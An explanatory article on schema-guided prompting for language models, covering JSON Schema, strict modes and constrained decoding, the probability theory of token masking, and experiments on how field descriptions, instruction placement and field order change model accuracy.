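# Schema-guided prompting: how structured task definitions change what language models do

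## What a schema is and how it reaches a language model

Schema-guided prompting means giving a large language model a written definition of the answer it has to produce. This definition, the schema, sets out the answer's fields, what each field means and the values it may take. Programmers use schemas mainly so that other software can read the model's output. For example, a database can take an order number from a labelled field far more easily than from a paragraph of prose. But a schema is also text that the model responds to, so researchers have begun to ask whether it changes what an answer contains as well as its layout. Most of their experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

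A task definition is any written, structured statement of what a model should do. Schemas, instruction files and codebooks (the manuals of categories that social scientists give to human coders) are all task definitions. A free-form answer is written in ordinary prose, with no required format.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rare word is often split into several. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. This repeats until the answer is complete.

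Developers who build on a commercial model send it requests through an API (application programming interface), and a request usually has two parts. The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, such as an instruction to sort messages for a furniture shop's support desk. The user prompt holds the material for that request, such as one customer's message. The software joins the two into a single sequence, with markers to show where each begins, and the model adds its output to the end.

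A schema can therefore affect an answer in two ways. Its text can be part of the input sequence, like any other instruction, or the software can use the schema as it picks each token to rule out those that would break the format. Products differ in which method they use, and several use both.

### A schema for a support ticket

Most schemas for language models describe answers in JSON, a text format that stores data as pairs of keys and values. The usual language for writing them is JSON Schema. Here is a small one for the furniture shop:

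```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "sentiment": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["positive", "neutral", "negative"],
      "description": "The customer's attitude towards the company."
    },
    "quote": {
      "type": ["string", "null"],
      "description": "The customer's exact words that best support the label. Null if there are none."
    }
  },
  "required": ["sentiment", "quote"],
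  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The answer has two fields, `sentiment` and `quote`. The first is an enum, a field whose value must come from a fixed list. The second takes either a string of text or null, an explicit empty value. Each has a field description, which is free text about its purpose. Both are listed under `required`, so the answer must include them. The last line forbids fields the schema does not declare, as Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* explains. Without that line, JSON Schema allows extra fields.

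Suppose a customer writes: "My desk came with a cracked leg. This is the second one you have sent me broken." A valid answer would be:

```json
{"sentiment": "negative", "quote": "This is the second one you have sent me broken."}
```

An off-schema answer might be:

```json
{"mood": "frustrated", "quote": "This is the second one you have sent me broken."}
```

A person would understand the second answer, but a program that looks for `sentiment` would find nothing, and "frustrated" would not be a legal value even under the right key. Real failures are similar. In AI4RA's *Structured outputs ablation* (2026), a test on research-grant notices, a model wrote `total_intended_award_amount` where the schema had `total_intended_amount`.

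Another customer writes only: "Could you send me the invoice for order 4471?" Nothing in that message expresses an attitude, and the schema leaves room for that:

```json
{"sentiment": "neutral", "quote": null}
```

The `quote` field is required, so leaving it out would break the schema. Null is an escape value here, an allowed value that lets the model give no answer. The `sentiment` field has no escape value. If a ticket has an attachment but no text, the model must still output one of three labels, and any of them will be a fabrication, meaning a concrete value for which the input gives no evidence.

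### Ways of applying a schema

The same ticket schema can reach a model in several ways, which differ in what they guarantee and in whether the model receives the schema's text.

| Way of applying the schema | What it guarantees | Does the schema's text reach the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-only schema | Nothing | Yes, all of it |
| JSON mode | JSON that parses, in any arrangement | Only if the developer also puts it in a prompt |
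| Strict schema mode in a commercial API | A match with the schema, with a few exceptions | Yes, though vendors differ in how much they disclose |
| Constrained decoding in some open-source software | A match with the supported parts of the schema, if the answer finishes | No, unless the developer adds it |
| Function calling without strict mode | No match with the schema | Yes |
| Function calling with strict mode | As for strict schema mode | Yes |

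With a prompt-only schema, the developer pastes the schema into the prompt and asks the model to follow it. The baseline instruction in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) begins "You must respond with a single JSON object matching this schema" and forbids any surrounding prose. A harsher variant adds capital letters and a warning that answers starting with prose "will be rejected". Both instructions are only text, so the model can still produce any token. The schema doesn't have to be written in formal JSON Schema. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a template for customer emails in which the value of `urgency` is "low|medium|high" and the value of `product_mentioned` is "string or null". It recommends putting the template before the email.

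JSON mode is an API setting that guarantees parseable JSON but not any particular fields, so the answer with `mood` and "frustrated" would pass. The developer must still ask for JSON in words. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, a model without this instruction may output blank space until it reaches its length limit, so the API returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the input.

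#### Strict schema mode and constrained decoding

Strict schema mode is meant to make the output match a given schema, usually through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the schema. In the procedure that OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes, the software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are legal. After each token, it works out which tokens the rules allow next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For the ticket, once the output has reached `{"sentiment": "`, only tokens that can begin "positive", "neutral" or "negative" are allowed. The model then picks from those tokens according to its own probabilities.

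The guarantee does not hold when the model refuses a request on safety grounds, because the refusal replaces the structured answer, or when the answer reaches the length limit and is cut off. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the API does not guarantee the capitalisation of enum values, so "Conversation topic 3" in the schema can come back as "Conversation Topic 3" with no error. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may lead to a refusal.

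Strict modes also support only part of JSON Schema. OpenAI requires every field to be marked as required, so a developer who wants an optional field has to allow null, as the ticket schema does for `quote`. Anthropic permits up to 24 optional fields per request. Both companies return an error when a schema uses an unsupported feature. Some open-source software silently ignores the feature, which is worse for developers who assume it is being enforced.

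The order of the fields matters because each finished field becomes part of the text the model uses to write later fields. OpenAI's models write fields in the order of the schema, while Anthropic's write required fields first and optional ones after. In the ticket schema, the model writes a label and then a quotation to support it; if the fields were reversed, it would write the quotation first. Some developers therefore add a reasoning field before the answer field, so that the model writes out its reasoning first.

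#### Whether the model receives the schema's text

Commercial services that enforce a schema generally also give the model its text. Anthropic adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, and bills the developer for the extra tokens. Most of the helpers in its programming libraries also remove constraints that the API cannot enforce, such as a minimum of 100 for a number, and write them into the field description instead. The model can then read the limit but is not forced to follow it, so some of the helpers check the result afterwards. According to Google's *Structured outputs*, titles and descriptions in the Gemini API "help guide the model".

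OpenAI's guide is vaguer about where the schema's text goes, though it recommends clear key names and descriptions. An experiment in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (Lin, 2026) gives better evidence. Ten configurations of GPT and Claude models sorted 48 short workplace messages into four categories with nonsense names such as "tomil" and "varek". With no definitions, nine of the ten scored between 21% and 33%, where guessing would give 25%. The tenth, GPT-4.1, reached 46% by using only two of the labels, which happened to suit the test set. When the definitions appeared only in the schema's descriptions, scores ranged from 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 100% for GPT-5.5 and several others. The test covers a single small task, but the models had no other source for the definitions, so the descriptions must have reached them.

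Much open-source software does not show the schema to the model. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on one's own hardware, converts JSON schemas into grammars much as OpenAI does. In its notation, the rule for the ticket's label would be roughly `sentiment ::= "\"positive\"" | "\"neutral\"" | "\"negative\""`. But llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* states that the program does not put the schema into the prompt, except for tool calling, and that "the model has no visibility into the schema". Liquid AI's *Structured output*, written for users of that company's models in llama.cpp, repeats the point and adds that the model may emit the shortest string that fits unless the developer describes the fields in the prompt.

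vLLM, a program for serving models to many users at once, appears to behave in the same way. *How does VLLM handle jsons for guided prompting*, a thread on the project's forum, has a reply saying that neither the schema nor its field descriptions enter the prompt, although the reply looks automated. The official advice in vLLM's *Structured Outputs* fits that account. The developers suggest writing the schema and instructions for filling its fields into the prompt as well, and say that this "can improve the results notably in most cases". They give no measurements.

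Even when a schema serves only as a filter, its key names reach the model. The filter forces the key `sentiment` into the output, where the word can influence the value that follows. A clear key name therefore helps in llama.cpp too. The model doesn't receive the field description or the list of permitted enum labels, so the software blocks "frustrated" without the model having been given the alternatives. In the ticket schema, the sentence about using null when there are no supporting words therefore has no effect unless the developer repeats it in the prompt.

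#### Function calling

Function calling, also known as tool calling, uses schemas differently. The developer describes functions that the application can run, such as one that looks up an order, and gives a schema for each function's inputs. The model can select a function that seems useful and write a call with values for its inputs. The application then runs the function and sends back the result. A developer who only wants data can define a function called `record_ticket`, give it the ticket schema and keep the values from the call.

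In function calling, the text of the schema certainly reaches the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the API inserts the function definitions into the system message, in a syntax the company trained its models on, and charges for them as input. Without strict mode, adherence to the schema is "best effort". Google Cloud gives the examples of a model sending the text "2" instead of the number 2, or leaving out a required field. With strict mode, constrained decoding applies to the call as it does to any structured answer.

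### Origins

The idea predates commercial chatbots. From about 2019 to 2021, researchers working on dialogue systems, such as those that book restaurant tables, gave their models a schema for each service with short descriptions of its fields, so that one model could handle services absent from its training. Google's Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, released in 2019, became a common test of this ability. OpenAI introduced function calling on 13 June 2023, according to *Function calling*, a copy of its older documentation. It added JSON mode at its developer conference that year and strict schemas on 6 August 2024. By then it had trained a version of GPT-4o to follow complicated schemas, which brought the model to 93% on the company's own benchmark, and it added constrained decoding to prevent the remaining errors. Anthropic's equivalent had a beta version dated 13 November 2025. *Improving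 Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) announced Google's wider support for JSON Schema that same month.

### Shape, content and quality

People who say that a schema "works" may mean any of three things. The first is that the output has the right shape, which a program can check without access to the customer's message. The second is that the schema changes the content of the answers. Testing this requires running the same messages with and without the schema, or with two versions of it, and comparing the answers. The third is that the schema makes the answers better, and judging that requires a standard, such as labels that people have verified.

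In the ticket schema, the wording of a field's description can change an answer's content without changing its shape. Suppose a customer writes that the delivery driver was charming and the desk is useless. A model might answer "positive" if the description asks for the attitude towards the company, and "negative" if it asks about the product. Both answers would pass validation, but validation can't determine which is better, because that depends on what the support team wanted to know.

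Constrained decoding guarantees only the shape of the output. Lin's models used the same output schema whether or not they had definitions, and without definitions most of them sorted the messages about as well as random guessing would. OpenAI warns that a model can still get a step of an equation wrong inside valid JSON, and that it may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. The company's guide accidentally includes an example of a valid but wrong response. Some of its sample code sends the model a description of *Attention Is All You Need*, a well-known paper on neural networks, but the example response below it describes an imaginary paper on interstellar navigation by "Dr. Stella Voyager". The response satisfies the schema in every field, though the mismatch is surely an editing slip and not a model's mistake.

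Vendors' promises can blur the distinction between an answer's structure and its quality. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* advertises a guaranteed structure "without any impact to model performance". If "performance" means accuracy, the quoted phrase is a claim about quality, which can be tested only by comparing answers with and without the schema. Researchers who make that comparison often report a format cost, or "format tax", which is the accuracy of free-form answers minus the accuracy of structured ones. A positive figure means that the structured answers were less accurate. The measure needs questions with known answers, so it cannot capture how a schema changes a model's opinions or the variety of its stories, though these changes may be large.

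## What probability theory predicts

The probability that a language model gives a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the text before it:

```
P(answer) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1-2) × ...
```

The vertical bar means "given". A schema can change this product in three ways: the model can read the schema in the prompt, it can respond to the keys and earlier values in its own output, and the software can block some of its tokens. Only the blocking follows a fixed formula, so it is the only change that probability theory predicts exactly.

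### Three routes from a schema to an answer

A schema in the prompt comes before every token of the answer, so it can change the conditional probability of each one. Lin's test with nonsense category names showed how large the effect can be when the model has no other source for the definitions. But probability theory can't predict whether a particular field description will help, because that depends on what the model learned in training.

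The keys in the output also influence the values that follow them, even when the software forces the keys into the output, so a key can act as an instruction. Le (2026) tested this in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* by replacing the key `steps` with a sentence telling the model to solve the problem step by step. With everything else fixed, accuracy on maths problems rose for some models and fell for others.

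Field order matters for the same reason. A perfectly consistent model would produce the same pairs in either order, because P(label) × P(quote | label) and P(quote) × P(label | quote) equal the same joint probability. Language models are not that consistent. To give a maths answer before its reasoning, a model would have to average over all the reasoning it might have written, in only a few tokens. *Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Qwen2.5-7B was asked for answers before reasoning, its accuracy fell by as much as 67% relative to the usual order.

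The penalty comes from writing left to right. Diffusion language models start with every position blank and first fill in the ones they are most confident about, wherever those are. LLaDA, one such model, lost at most 14% in the same tests, apparently because it often settled the reasoning before the answer even when the answer came first on the page. A fixed field order therefore restricts these models. *DConstrain* (2026) compared fixed and free field order on 2,495 function-calling tasks. Free order raised DiffusionGemma's accuracy from 37% to 82% and LLaDA2.2's from 73% to 82%, and every output matched the schema in both conditions.

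### Blocking tokens when the schema allows the correct answer

Once constrained decoding has ruled out the forbidden tokens, the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1, so the software divides each of them by their total, Z:

```
P_masked(token | text so far) = P(token | text so far) / Z    if the schema allows the token
                              = 0                             if it does not
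```

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, used this formula to prove that masking can't hurt under certain conditions. The prompt must be the same with and without the mask, and so must any reasoning that comes before the answer. The correct answer must also satisfy the schema. In that case the mask never blocks a token of the correct answer, and multiplying the formula over all its tokens gives:

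```
P_masked(correct answer) = P(correct answer) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × Zn)
```

Each Z is a sum of probabilities, so neither it nor the product of the Zs can exceed 1. Dividing by that product therefore can't lower the probability of the correct answer, and it raises that probability if the mask removes any token with a positive probability along the way.

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 42, and the model gives "42" a probability of 0.5, "forty-two" 0.3 and "41" 0.2. For simplicity, assume each is a single token. A schema that requires an integer blocks "forty-two", which leaves a total probability of Z = 0.7. The probability of "42" rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71.

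The factors multiply over several tokens. If the model also has a 0.2 chance of opening with prose instead of the required brace, its chance of producing the correct JSON without masking is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Masking divides that by 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, which again gives 0.71.

The integer constraint also raises the probability of the wrong answer, "41", from 0.2 to 0.29. The odds of "42" over "41" stay at five to two, because the constraint contains no information about which integer is right. A tighter constraint can favor the right answer. If the question asks for the number of shoes in a stack of complete pairs, the developer can require an even number, which raises the probability of "42" to 1. Nguyen and colleagues call such rules validity constraints and expect larger gains from them than from rules about format alone.

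The theorem also depends on a strict definition of "correct". Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it is right and in the required format, so "forty-two" scores zero. A marker who accepted both spellings would measure an accuracy of 0.8 without masking and 0.71 with it. With the same probabilities, masking therefore raises accuracy by 21 percentage points under the strict rule but lowers it by 9 under the lenient one, which helps explain why studies of constrained decoding disagree.

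Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, start from the same algebra but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They treat the logarithm of 1/Z as a penalty at each token and call the total a "projection tax". When Z is small, the mask forces the model to write text it would rarely produce and then continue from it. In their example, the question is "If 3(2x-1) = 81, what is x?" and the schema allows only an `answer` field. Constrained decoding produced 27, the value of 2x-1, with a probability of 0.46. When the model first wrote an unconstrained draft and then filled in the schema with the draft in view, it assigned a probability of nearly 1 to the correct answer, 14.

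The two results don't conflict, because they use different baselines. A hypothetical model usually answers in prose and is right 90% of the time when it does. It has a 1% chance of opening with a brace, and after a brace it is right half the time. Without masking, it produces correct JSON 0.5% of the time. Masking raises that to 50%, a hundredfold gain, as the theorem predicts. But for a user who could have used the prose answer, masking lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%.

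### When the schema excludes the correct answer

If the schema doesn't permit the correct answer, masking reduces that answer's probability to zero and redistributes it among wrong answers. For example, a support ticket might say nothing about a warranty, while the schema requires the `warranty` field to be either "active" or "expired". Without masking, the model might give "not stated" a probability of 0.9, "expired" 0.09 and "active" 0.01. With masking, Z is 0.1, so the software multiplies the probabilities of the two permitted answers by ten, which raises "expired" to 0.9 and "active" to 0.1.

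That number is as high as the model's original confidence that the ticket didn't contain the answer. The finished JSON doesn't show the difference. Software could record Z before rescaling and treat a very small value as a warning that the model was likely to answer outside the schema. The warning would be ambiguous, because Z is also small when the model merely prefers different punctuation. Adding an escape value such as null to the schema restores the theorem's condition, but the model must still choose that value. Experiments with unanswerable questions show how often models do.

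A schema can exclude acceptable answers by accident. Models often wrap JSON in Markdown code fences, which many programs strip off. A schema that forbids the fences blocks an answer the developer would have accepted, and Nguyen and colleagues note that this is enough to break their assumption.

The best measurements of the damage come from programming. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) studied a decoder that blocks type errors in TypeScript. It also blocks some legal code, such as calls to functions defined later in the program. When a small model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote programs without constraints, 4,231 of them compiled. The decoder's checker would have rejected 982 of these.

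In a task that involved counting palindromes, the model had written `is`, the start of a call to its own function `isPalindrome`, when the decoder blocked the rest of the name. The model instead completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong results.

Biagiola and colleagues then switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, where they could write a constraint that allowed everything legal. The constraint raised the share of correct outputs by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. When they removed legal features from the constraint one by one, correctness fell by as much as 97%. Whether the technique helped or hurt depended on what the constraint left out, as the theorem's condition would suggest.

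### The distortion from step-by-step masking

Even a schema that permits the correct answer can skew the model's choice among valid answers, because the mask checks only whether a token can lead to a valid answer, not how likely the model is to reach one after choosing that token.

Suppose the furniture shop's schema has a `product` field that allows only "oak shelf" and "pine desk", and a customer describes a wooden desk without naming it. The model starts with "oak" with probability 0.9 and "pine" with probability 0.1. After "oak", it would continue with "desk" with probability 0.9 and "shelf" with probability 0.1, but the shop sells no oak desk. After "pine", it would always write "desk".

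"Oak" and "pine" can both start a valid answer, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1. If the model picks "oak", it then has to write "shelf". An unbiased method would discard the invalid answers and keep the relative probabilities of the rest. "Oak shelf" has an original probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and "pine desk" has 0.10, so their shares would be 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.47 and 0.10 / 0.19 ≈ 0.53.

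| Answer | No constraint | Step-by-step masking | True conditioning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| oak desk (not in the schema) | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| oak shelf | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| pine desk | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.53 |

The theorem still holds here, since neither valid answer became less likely. But all of the probability of "oak desk" went to "oak shelf". The probability of "pine desk" did not change, because the mask blocked no tokens along its path.

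Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this bias with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*. They asked the model for a string of zeros and ones ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. When they added a grammar that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string starting with 1, the share ending in 1 dropped to 30%. About half the time the model began with 0, after which the grammar allowed only 00000.

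They proposed a correction called grammar-aligned decoding. Before rescaling, the software multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, writing freely from that point, would finish with a valid answer. That chance is 0.1 for "oak" and 1 for "pine", which gives the 0.09 and 0.10 in the example. With a real schema, nobody can compute the chance exactly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation.

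Park and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates it. It begins as ordinary masking, records how much probability each attempt loses to invalid continuations, and uses this to adjust the next attempt. With enough samples it converges to the right distribution, but on some problems it had barely improved after 2,000. Its effect on correctness was also mixed. On one programming problem ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and ordinary masking produced 12, while on another ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes the algorithm as inefficient in practice and proposes another sampling method.

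Training a small model in advance to estimate the correction takes less computation. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Parser Already Knows*, using information that the masking software already keeps about its place in the grammar. The resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the target than masking's, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, and the method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking. Their tests covered database queries and logical formulas, but not JSON schemas.

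It is hard to say how much this bias matters for an ordinary JSON schema. A free-text field accepts almost any continuation, so it has few dead ends. An enum is riskier, because the model may start writing a label that isn't in the list and have to finish with a listed one that begins the same way. Putting the list of labels in the prompt should help, because a model that has read it is less likely to start writing "oak desk". This gives a theoretical reason for vLLM's advice to include the schema in the prompt even when the software enforces it.

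### What the theorem leaves open

Nguyen and colleagues' theorem compares masked and unmasked answers to the same prompt. Most practical comparisons also change the prompt, by adding a schema or an instruction to write JSON. The theorem doesn't cover the effect of that change, which may matter more than masking. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found that most of the accuracy open-weight models lost with structured output was lost when the prompt asked for a format, before any masking.

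The theorem also does not compare two versions of a key. Le derives a partial answer from Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that limits how far an average score can move when one distribution replaces another. If a better key improves the unconstrained model's score by more than the sum of the limits for the two keys, some improvement remains after masking. However, the limits are loose. With Z = 0.7 in a single step, as in the "42" example, the formula allows a shift of up to 42 percentage points, twice the actual one. The limit falls below 10 points only if the allowed tokens hold about 98% of the probability. Le's condition is therefore most useful for a model that already follows the schema nearly all the time.

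The proof has a further gap because it holds the reasoning fixed. A reasoning field in a JSON object is itself constrained text, and the surrounding format may change what the model writes there. Suppose a model reasons soundly 80% of the time, and answers correctly 90% of the time after sound reasoning and 10% after flawed reasoning. Its accuracy is 74%. Now suppose that writing inside JSON cuts the share of sound reasoning to 50%, while masking raises the two success rates to 95% and 15%. Accuracy falls to 55%, even though masking improved the chance of a correct answer after each kind of reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues accept this and describe the effect of constraints on reasoning as indeterminate in general.

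Finally, the theorem is about sampling, in which the software draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. Many developers set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to 0, so that the software always picks the most likely token. Nguyen and colleagues ran most of their experiments this way. One guarantee still holds at temperature 0. If the model would have written a correct and valid answer without masking, it writes the same answer with masking, because each token was already the most likely and the schema allows them all.

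The predicted gain may not appear, however. Suppose "forty-two" has a probability of 0.4, "41" has 0.35 and "42" has 0.25. Masking "forty-two" raises "42" to about 0.42, but software that always picks the most likely token will choose "41". Picking the most likely token at each step can also miss the most likely valid answer, as it would with the oak shelf.

There is some evidence that low temperatures make the problem worse. Biagiola and colleagues found that the type-checking decoder led to programs to which the model assigned a significantly lower probability than its unconstrained ones on 22% of tasks at a temperature of 0.1 and on 16% at a temperature of 1. Training can recover some of the loss. *GrammarRL* (2026) describes a method that adapts models to a grammar and improves their results by 9.8 points on average when the software always takes the most likely allowed token. On two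 of three tasks, this matched or beat beam search, a slower procedure that keeps and compares several partial answers.

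## Experiments that change only the schema's wording or the place of an instruction

To test whether a description or key name helps a model, researchers change only that text, keep the questions and output structure the same, and compare the answers. Dialogue researchers ran such tests in 2021, before commercial APIs accepted schemas.

### Paraphrased schemas in dialogue systems

Lee, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *SGD-X*, pointed out that the supposedly new services in Google's Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset were less unfamiliar than they seemed. A few people had written all the schemas in a similar style, and 65% of the slot names in those services also appeared in the training data. (A slot is the dialogue researchers' word for a field.)

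Lee, Gupta and colleagues hired more than 400 crowdworkers to rewrite the names and descriptions in all 45 schemas, producing five paraphrases of each. Workers who wrote names generally saw only the descriptions, and vice versa. The researchers then tested two leading models that had been trained only on the original wording. Averaged over the five paraphrases, joint goal accuracy, the share of dialogue turns in which a model gets every slot right, fell from 60.5% to 49.9% for one model and from 72.6% to 64.0% for the other.

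Very small changes in wording caused some of the errors. When a user asked about the weather in Portland, one model filled in the city if the slot was named "city" and described as "Name of the city", but left it empty if the slot was named "city name" and described as "Name of place". When another user wanted to pay with a Visa card, the model chose "credit card" for a slot named "payment method" but "app balance" for one named "money withdrawal source". The model may have associated the word "withdrawal" with a banking schema from its training, although that slot's description also mentioned an app balance.

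Much of this fragility came from training on schemas with too little variety in wording. When Lee, Gupta and colleagues used Google Translate to translate schemas into Mandarin, Korean or Japanese and back, then added the results to the training data, the stronger model's accuracy on the paraphrases rose from 64.0% to 70.8%.

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Description-Driven Task-Oriented Dialog Modeling*, trained the same model with full descriptions, short names, or random strings made by scrambling the letters of the names. Clear wording mattered most when the model had to rely on the schema to learn what a field meant. On MultiWOZ 2.4, whose schema is the same in training and testing, their largest model scored almost as well with random strings (73.6%) as with descriptions (75.9%), because it could memorise what each string stood for. On the Schema-Guided Dialogue data, which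 includes new services, it scored 86.4% with descriptions, 79.7% with names and 64.8% with random strings.

Current models have seen far more varied text, so these figures don't apply to them. Paraphrases can still lower performance. *SAGE* (2026) used the SGD-X paraphrases to test software that grades dialogue agents. The F1 score of G-Eval, which uses a language model as the judge, fell from 0.784 to 0.498. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. G-Eval's score barely varied among the five paraphrases, so one badly written version can't explain the fall.

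### Moving a definition between the prompt and the schema

Lin's experiment with nonsense labels began with a classifier that kept putting short keyword searches into a category meant only for full questions. Rewriting the definition in the schema didn't help, but moving the same text into the system prompt immediately improved the results.

Lin designed the 48-message test to find out whether this was a general pattern. Its four categories, with 12 messages each, describe how a message presents an argument: a conclusion followed by a reason, a reason followed by a conclusion, a conclusion with no reason, or a reason with the conclusion left unstated. For example, "We should cancel the launch. The servers can't handle the load." belongs in the first category.

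The design depends on the invented labels. If the label were `conclusion_first`, a model could sort many of the messages without a definition, and moving the definition would make no difference. Lin found that many tasks with a more natural setup failed as tests in this way, with strong models getting everything right wherever the definitions were. Most models scored near chance without definitions, which confirms that the invented names don't reveal what the labels mean.

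Lin tested six models, four both with and without a reasoning setting that lets the model work through a problem before it answers. Each configuration sorted the 48 messages five times in every condition, in a different order each time. The table shows the average accuracy in percent. The first three columns of figures differ only in where the definitions appear.

| Configuration | Field description | System prompt | User prompt | Correct system prompt, wrong schema | Field description plus reasoning field |
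| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1 | 89.6 | 74.6 | 86.7 | 97.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 93.8 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73.3 | – |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8 | 52.5 | 58.8 | 7.1 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 78.3 | 65.8 | 97.5 |
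| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium reasoning | 81.7 | 83.3 | 78.8 | 63.8 | 99.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 100 | 96.3 | 93.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium reasoning | 97.9 | 98.8 | 97.9 | 94.2 | – |

For eight of the ten configurations, putting definitions in the system prompt or in the field description gave results within two points of each other. But five of those eight scored at or near 100% with either placement, so the test couldn't have detected a difference. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 without reasoning did better with the system prompt, by 12.5 and 11.3 points. Lin therefore recommends the system prompt as a safe default for definitions.

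The schema itself may not have caused those two gaps. Lin also tested keeping the definitions in the system prompt but wrapping them in a block of JSON. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 78.8%, about the same as with the schema, and GPT-4.1's fell to 82.9%, roughly halfway to its accuracy with the schema. JSON formatting may therefore explain much of the gap for these two models, though Lin describes its effect as minor. Both models were also less accurate with the definitions in the user prompt than in the schema. GPT-5.4 scored 23 points lower with them in the user prompt than in the system prompt, the largest placement effect in the experiment.

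A 12.5-point gap is also only six messages out of 48. The models sorted these messages in much the same way on repeated runs, but those runs don't measure how they would do on others. When Lin tried tasks with several fields, placement had no reliable effect. The evidence that models use field descriptions as instructions is much stronger, because adding definitions to them raised every configuration's accuracy by at least 28 points over labels alone.

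### When the prompt and the schema disagree

Lin also tested conflicts between the two sources. The system prompt kept the correct definitions, while the schema gave each category another category's definition. A model that ignored the schema would keep its old score, and one that followed only the schema would score zero.

Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7.1%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was mostly applying the wrong definitions, not just confused by the contradiction. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73.3%, and the reasoning setting barely helped. GPT-5.5 had scored 100% in the placement test wherever the definitions were, so that test gave no sign of this drop.

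GPT-4.1 lost 2.9 points and GPT-5.4 without reasoning gained 2.5, each a change of about one message. Lin concludes that the schema influenced even the models that made less use of it in the placement test, but changes this small here don't support that claim.

Developers are more likely to create milder conflicts than to scramble every definition. They might update a category in the prompt but forget the copy in the schema, or forbid guessing in the prompt while the schema requires a value. Lin didn't test such conflicts, so the size of the risk in ordinary use is unknown. It is still sensible to keep one master copy of each definition and generate any other copies from it.

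### Reasoning fields and field order

In Lin's experiment, adding a required reasoning field before the label, while keeping the definitions in the schema, helped most. The five configurations that had room to improve gained between 15 and 24 points, and each did better than it had with the definitions in the system prompt.

The most surprising result came from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its built-in reasoning setting made no real difference to accuracy (82.9% without it, 81.7% with it), but the reasoning field raised accuracy to over 97% whether that setting was on or off. GPT-5.4 reached 100% with either the built-in setting or the field.

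Lin suggests that the extra field makes models engage more fully with the definitions in the schema. But Lin didn't test a reasoning field with the definitions in the system prompt. The field might have helped just as much there, in which case the gain would have little to do with the schema's descriptions.

In *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse*, Castillo (2024) tested how the position of the reasoning field affects GPT-4o's accuracy on logic and spatial puzzles, such as how many pieces result from two parallel cuts through a triangle. He showed the model one of two schemas, identical except for the order of `reasoning` and `answer`, and rejected any response with the keys in the wrong order. Accuracy was 46.7% with the reasoning first and 33.3% with the answer first. He did only three runs on a small set of questions, and the margins of error overlap, but a paired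 test, which compares the two formats question by question, found a significant difference (p < 0.01).

Another blog post, *Does Field Ordering Affect Model Performance?*, reports almost no effect of field order. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, named the style of a painting. Changing the order moved their accuracy by less than two points, sometimes up and sometimes down. In a harder version, the models had to turn the style into a number and then pick a string with that number of letters. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy rose from 3.9% to 10.2% when it reasoned first, but the other three models' accuracy changed by less than two points. All four did so badly on this harder task that the results are weak evidence about field order.

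The two posts are compatible if written reasoning helps with some tasks and not others. A puzzle about cuts has steps that a model can write down and build on, while recognising a painter's style probably has fewer, so answering at once would do less harm. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that, on a reasoning problem, a prompting method called STAR stopped working once other instructions made the model state its conclusion first.

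Developers don't always control the order of a schema's keys. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo traces a drop in accuracy on school maths problems to Google's API, which sorted the keys alphabetically at the time. This put `answer` before `reasoning`, so the model answered first even though the prompt asked for reasoning first. Renaming `answer` to `solution` would have put the reasoning first.

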